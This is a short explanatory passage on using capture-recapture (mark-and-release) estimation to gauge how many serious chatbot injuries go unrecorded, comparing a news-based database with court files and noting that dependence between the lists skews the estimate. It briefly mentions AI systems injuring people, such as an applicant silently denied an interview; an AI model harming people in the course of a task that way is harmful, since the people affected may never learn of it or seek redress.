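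Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes help estimate how many cases are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a news-based database lists 100 serious chatbot injuries, court files contain 40, and 20 appear in both. The database then includes half of the injuries in the court files. If it also includes half of all injuries, there are about 200 in total, and the two lists together contain 120 of them.

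The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but they aren't, because reporters often learn of an injury from the lawsuit. If 10 of the 20 shared cases entered the database only for that reason, the database would otherwise have contained 90 injuries, including 10 of the courts' 40, and the estimate would rise to 360. The estimate would also miss any injury that neither reporters nor lawyers could have found, such as an interview that an applicant never knew she had been denied.
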